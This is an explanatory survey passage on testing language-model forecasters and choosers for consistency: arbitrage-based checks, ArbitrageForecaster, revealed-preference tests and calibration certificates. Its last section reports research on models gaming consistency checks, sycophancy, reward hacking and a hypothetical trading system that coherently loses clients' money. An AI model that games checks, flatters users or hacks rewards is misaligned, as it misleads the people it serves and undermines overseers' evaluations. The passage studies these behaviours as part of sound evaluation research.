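The third rule covers predictions for successive years of quantities such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower. The table gives the percentage of cases with a violation score above 0.2. For a negation, that means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so any gap above 0.04 counts as a violation.

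The new prompt reduced the violations it targeted from 19 to 5 in 175 pairs, but it didn't reduce the others. Violations rose by five cases on rewording and by five on Bayes' rule. These increases are too small to show that the prompt made GPT-4 less consistent, but they count against the hope that fixing one kind of inconsistency would fix the rest.

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects. The researchers then made each suspect's record better or worse, for example by changing the number of previous crimes, and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Unlike the rules for chess and probability, the rule that a worse record shouldn't help a suspect get bail rests on a view about justice rather than on logic. Few people would dispute it, but a rule such as "a longer employment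 history should help" would be open to argument, and violating it wouldn't prove an error.

### Consistency and later accuracy

A consistency check can prove that a forecaster has made an error, but someone choosing between forecasters wants to know which is more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether the more consistent models also turned out to be more accurate. They generated the checks automatically:

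1. They collected 242 questions from two prediction platforms and used 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended, and all had known outcomes.
2. GPT-4o combined these into sets of related questions, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B".
3. A language model rated how relevant the questions in each combination were to one another. This removed odd combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lankan rice production.
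4. Another check by a language model rejected sets whose logic was wrong, such as a supposed negation that wasn't the exact opposite of the original.
5. The forecaster answered each question separately.

Paleka and colleagues used ten rules and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee. Their measure differs from the arbitrage profit used so far, because it assumes a different kind of market. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p receives ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. For a forecaster who gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the largest guaranteed profit is

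−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If the trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, the total profit is 2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)) if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it doesn't. The trader does best by making these equal, which gives the formula. For example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 allow a profit of about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so they allow the same arbitrage profit on the earlier measure, but on this one they allow 0.057. This measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can be a large change in the odds.

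Language models often failed these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on the platform questions and 52% on the news questions. Later models did much better on simpler tests. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested scored very well on nested events and mutually exclusive outcomes.

The table shows the correlation across forecasters between the trader's profit on some of the rules and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

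| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A and B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probability was the best guide to accuracy, while the simplest check, negation, gave opposite results on the two sets of questions. The check on the law of total probability was a poor guide when Paleka and colleagues compared different forecasters, but Potash compared different questions put to the same model and found that larger violations of this law accompany larger errors. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a check could help someone find a model's worst answers without helping them choose the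 best model.

Even the strong correlations should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers tested only eight language models, with and without written reasoning, and, as with Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, a stronger model may be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' Brier scores also correlated with their error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks together correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores. A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

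Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028. Testers can use them to compare forecasters years before anyone can calculate a Brier score.

### A forecaster built to pass the checks

If consistency and accuracy go together, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the system generates related questions, gets forecasts for all of them from an ordinary model, finds the prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for the original question. For rules without conditional probabilities, these prices are the KL projection described earlier, the coherent forecasts with the smallest KL divergence from the originals. For example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation become 0.449 and 0.551.

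ArbitrageForecaster can still be inconsistent on the rule it uses. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 to return about 0.55 for the original question, but combines 0.6 and 0.7 to return about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. Repeating the procedure on its own output narrows such gaps, but each repetition needs many more forecasts.

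With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary model, up to four rounds of ArbitrageForecaster made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, especially negation. They didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy. This fits the theory, because projection guarantees a better score only for the list of questions as a whole, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the repaired answers.

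Training on outcomes produced a more encouraging result. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on forecasting questions with known answers. Its guaranteed losses on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall, with falls of 75% for "A and B" and 67% for nested events, but its answers to questions and their negations became less consistent. The training didn't target consistency, so most of these checks remained a fair test of the trained model.

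### Tests that use every implication of an axiom

A list of ten rules can miss some kinds of incoherence, as with the three jurors' votes, where each pair of forecasts was coherent but all three together were not. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes basing tests on representation theorems instead. Under such a theorem, behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. So if a model's answers satisfy the axioms, no further test of the same answers could show that they conflict with that standard of rationality.

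De Finetti's theorem provides a consistency test for probabilities, and the arbitrage profit measures how far a model is from passing it. For choices, Andrews suggests Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem about someone who repeatedly spends a budget at different prices.

Suppose apples cost 2 dollars and oranges 1 dollar, and a shopper with 10 dollars buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. A basket of 2 apples and 4 oranges would have cost 8 dollars, so the shopper seems to prefer the first basket. The next day the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends 10 dollars on 2 apples and 4 oranges, although the first basket would now have cost 8 dollars. The second choice implies the opposite preference, so the two choices form a cycle.

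The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such cycles, including longer ones. If a chain of choices implies that basket X is at least as good as basket Y, the shopper must never have bought Y when X was strictly cheaper. Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. A utility function gives every basket a score, and the shopper buys the highest-scoring basket they can afford.

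Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly the purchases violate GARP. It is the largest fraction e such that the conflicts disappear when we count a basket as affordable only if it cost at most e times what the shopper spent. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets the difference between the index and 1 as the share of the budget that a person wastes through inconsistent choices, which is up to 20% here.

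Andrews points out a flaw in the index. Suppose the shopper's second basket had contained 3 apples and 4 oranges, costing 11 dollars. On the first day it would have cost exactly 10 dollars, the whole budget. The two choices still violate GARP, because the first basket was cheaper on the second day. But even a tiny reduction in the first budget makes the second basket unaffordable and removes the conflict, so the index is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, because exact ties then have probability zero.

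Language models do well on this kind of test. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average indices of 0.953 to 1.000 for four models choosing between risky investments, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 for people in similar experiments. When dividing money between themselves and others, the models scored 0.968 to 0.999 and people scored 0.860 to 0.967. In another dataset, from *GARP-EFM* (2026), only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP over 50 choices, and the group's average index was 0.870. Adding choices can lower the index but never raise it, so scores are comparable only between people and models that faced the same list of choices.

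A model can also score highly by following a very simple rule, such as always spending half the budget on each good, which satisfies GARP perfectly whatever the user needs. The test covers only differences in prices and budgets. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models were coherent about the economic content of a choice, but features with no economic meaning changed how they ranked investments. Andrews therefore recommends describing the same choice in several ways and counting conflicting answers as violations.

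The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a rain ticket pays 1 dollar if it rains on Saturday, and a dry ticket pays 1 dollar if it doesn't. When rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets 40, someone who dislikes risk buys 6 rain tickets and 5 dry ones. Buying more of the more expensive ticket makes sense only if they think the chance of rain is at least 60%. Then the prices swap, and with a larger budget the same person buys 10 rain tickets and 20 dry ones, which makes sense only if they think the chance of dry weather is at least 60%. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second set of tickets was too expensive for the first budget. But no single belief about the weather can explain both purchases. Andrews found no published test of language models that uses this theorem.

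Even a complete test depends on the choice of axioms. The standard behind the third theorem rules out avoiding bets with unknown odds, although avoiding them may be sensible for a system that faces real uncertainty. Andrews also recommends keeping the model in one role for each set of questions, since a model that plays a cautious retiree and then a young entrepreneur need not make the same choices in both roles.

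### What incoherence proves about calibration

Sometimes a tester wants to measure calibration rather than rationality. The rain forecaster at the beginning was perfectly calibrated on "rain" and on "no rain", although the two answers never added up to 1. The size of the incoherence therefore doesn't measure calibration error. Kato calculates how much calibration error one can prove from the answers.

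In Kato's example, a model answers two questions about each case, whether A is true and whether A is false. Its answers take four forms, all equally common:

| Case | Answer for "A" | Answer for "not A" | Distance from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The distance is half the gap between the two answers' sum and 1, which is the average change per answer needed to make them coherent. Averaged over the four cases, it is 3/16. The answers prove only that the model's calibration error is at least 1/16, not that it is at least 3/16.

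To see why, suppose that A is true in cases 2 and 4 and false in cases 1 and 3. All the answers for "A" are then correct. In cases 1 and 2 the model gives "not A" a probability of 1/2, and "not A" is true in one of the two, so these answers are calibrated. In case 3 the model gives 3/4 although "not A" is always true, and in case 4 it gives 1/4 although "not A" is always false, so each of these answers is off by 1/4. The average error is therefore 1/8 for "not A", zero for "A", and 1/16 over both questions.

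No other pattern of outcomes would give a lower figure. In case 3 the model gives 0 for "A" and 3/4 for "not A". If A were sometimes true in this case, the answer of 3/4 would be closer to the truth, but the error in the answer of 0 would grow by at least as much. The same applies to case 4. This conflict doesn't arise in cases 1 and 2, because calibration compares each answer with the average over all the cases in which the model gives that answer. The figure of 3/16 still holds under a stricter standard that requires the answers to be right on average for each pair of answers separately.

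A bound like this can be very unstable. If a model answers 0 and 0.5 half the time, and 1 and 0.5 the other half, nothing proves that it is miscalibrated. If the two 0.5s become 0.499 and 0.501, they no longer count as the same answer, and the provable error jumps to just over 0.25. Rounding to two decimals brings it back to zero. Kato avoids this by using a simulated bettor whose stake on each question can change only gradually as the stated probability changes. This bettor may prove less than the full error, but it can always prove some if the answers prove any error of this kind.

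The bettor learns how much to stake as the answers arrive and always assumes the worst possible outcome. If it still makes a profit on average, the model is miscalibrated by at least that much. Kato applies a statistical correction to this profit to get a lower bound on the miscalibration, which he calls a certificate. He fixed the analysis in advance and tested four text classifiers on a public dataset of news articles and another of encyclopedia entries. The classifiers answered 12 questions about each article and 47 about each entry.

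| Classifier | News articles | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | no certificate |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive, with at most a 5% chance that any of the seven bounds was too high. Jev has no certificate for the encyclopedia entries because it didn't meet the conditions Kato had set for going beyond the pilot study. The first evidence of miscalibration appeared after 170 to 1,580 items, depending on the classifier and dataset. Kato also estimated the calibration errors from the correct labels, and the certificates were between about half and nine-tenths of these estimates. A much simpler bettor, which kept the same stake whatever probability the classifier gave, did about as well. This suggests that most of the detectable error was basic, such as probabilities that are too high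 on average.

A certificate doesn't show which question has the bad answers. Suppose a model's probabilities for "A" and "not A" add up to 1.19 on average. The average calibration error of the two questions is then at least 0.095, so at least one of them has an error that large, but either one could be perfectly calibrated. The result also depends on the list of possible labels being complete, which Kato assumed for both datasets but didn't check. A certificate of zero doesn't prove the answers are good, because a classifier that gave every text the same coherent probabilities would also get zero.

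### Coherent answers, bad aims and training on the checks

A model can pass every test in this section and still behave very badly. Andrews notes that a model that satisfies all the axioms acts on some set of beliefs and some goal, but both "could be terrible". A trading system that consistently tried to lose its clients' money for its owner's benefit could get a perfect score on Afriat's test.

Making the answers coherent also removes the evidence that consistency tests rely on. The rain forecaster gave 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for "no rain" on half the days, and 0.3 and 0.5 on the rest. Projection changes the first pair to 0.6 and 0.4 and the second to 0.4 and 0.6. The forecasts now pass all the consistency checks they failed before, and the total Brier score improves from 0.46 to 0.44, as the theorem guarantees. But it still rains on 70% of the days that now have a forecast of 0.6, so forecasts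 that were perfectly calibrated are now off by 0.1.

Training a model on a consistency check weakens the check in a similar way. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. For instance, a model that answers 50% to every question passes several of their ten checks.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that developers should train models for consistency in general. They start from almost the same rule as Fluri and colleagues, that related inputs should produce suitably related outputs, and apply it to problems beyond probability. One such problem is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that changes its answer to match what the user believes violates the rule that irrelevant remarks shouldn't affect the answer. Pres and colleagues accept that models could satisfy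 a consistency measure with unhelpful answers, such as ones too cautious ever to contradict each other. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness or penalizing large changes to the model.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows that the effects of consistency training depend on how the model behaves before training. The experiments applied seven methods to open-weight models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. These methods reward similar answers across samples, formats or prompts, so they are broader than coherence penalties on probabilities. One method trained models to have the same internal activity whether or not a prompt contained a misleading cue. In tests of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, this method reduced the behavior in all 20 runs,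 by 55 percentage points on average. But it reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and raised it by 19 points on average.

The likely reason is that sycophancy was already a stable habit. The sycophantic models used much the same praise and agreement every time, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. Consistency training teaches a model to repeat what it says under ordinary conditions, so it helps only if the model's ordinary behaviour is good. Africa and Mani note that in an earlier experiment, the same method strengthened honest behaviour in models that already usually gave honest answers.

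Two comparisons narrow the conclusion. Training models on their own answers without selecting for consistency also reduced reward hacking, so consistency may not have caused the reduction. With the methods that train on selected answers, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama models with only basic training but hardly at all in versions that developers had already trained on human preferences. Consistency training may therefore carry much less risk after that stage, though all these models had artificially induced faults.

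Paleka and colleagues suggest making the checks harder to game by drawing them at random from a large set or by having a second model look for questions on which the first will be inconsistent. It also helps to keep some kinds of check out of training, because a model that improves on those too has probably learned something more general than how to pass particular tests. Even with these precautions, a developer still needs some questions with known answers, because errors that are consistent with one another can be found only by comparing the model's answers with outcomes.
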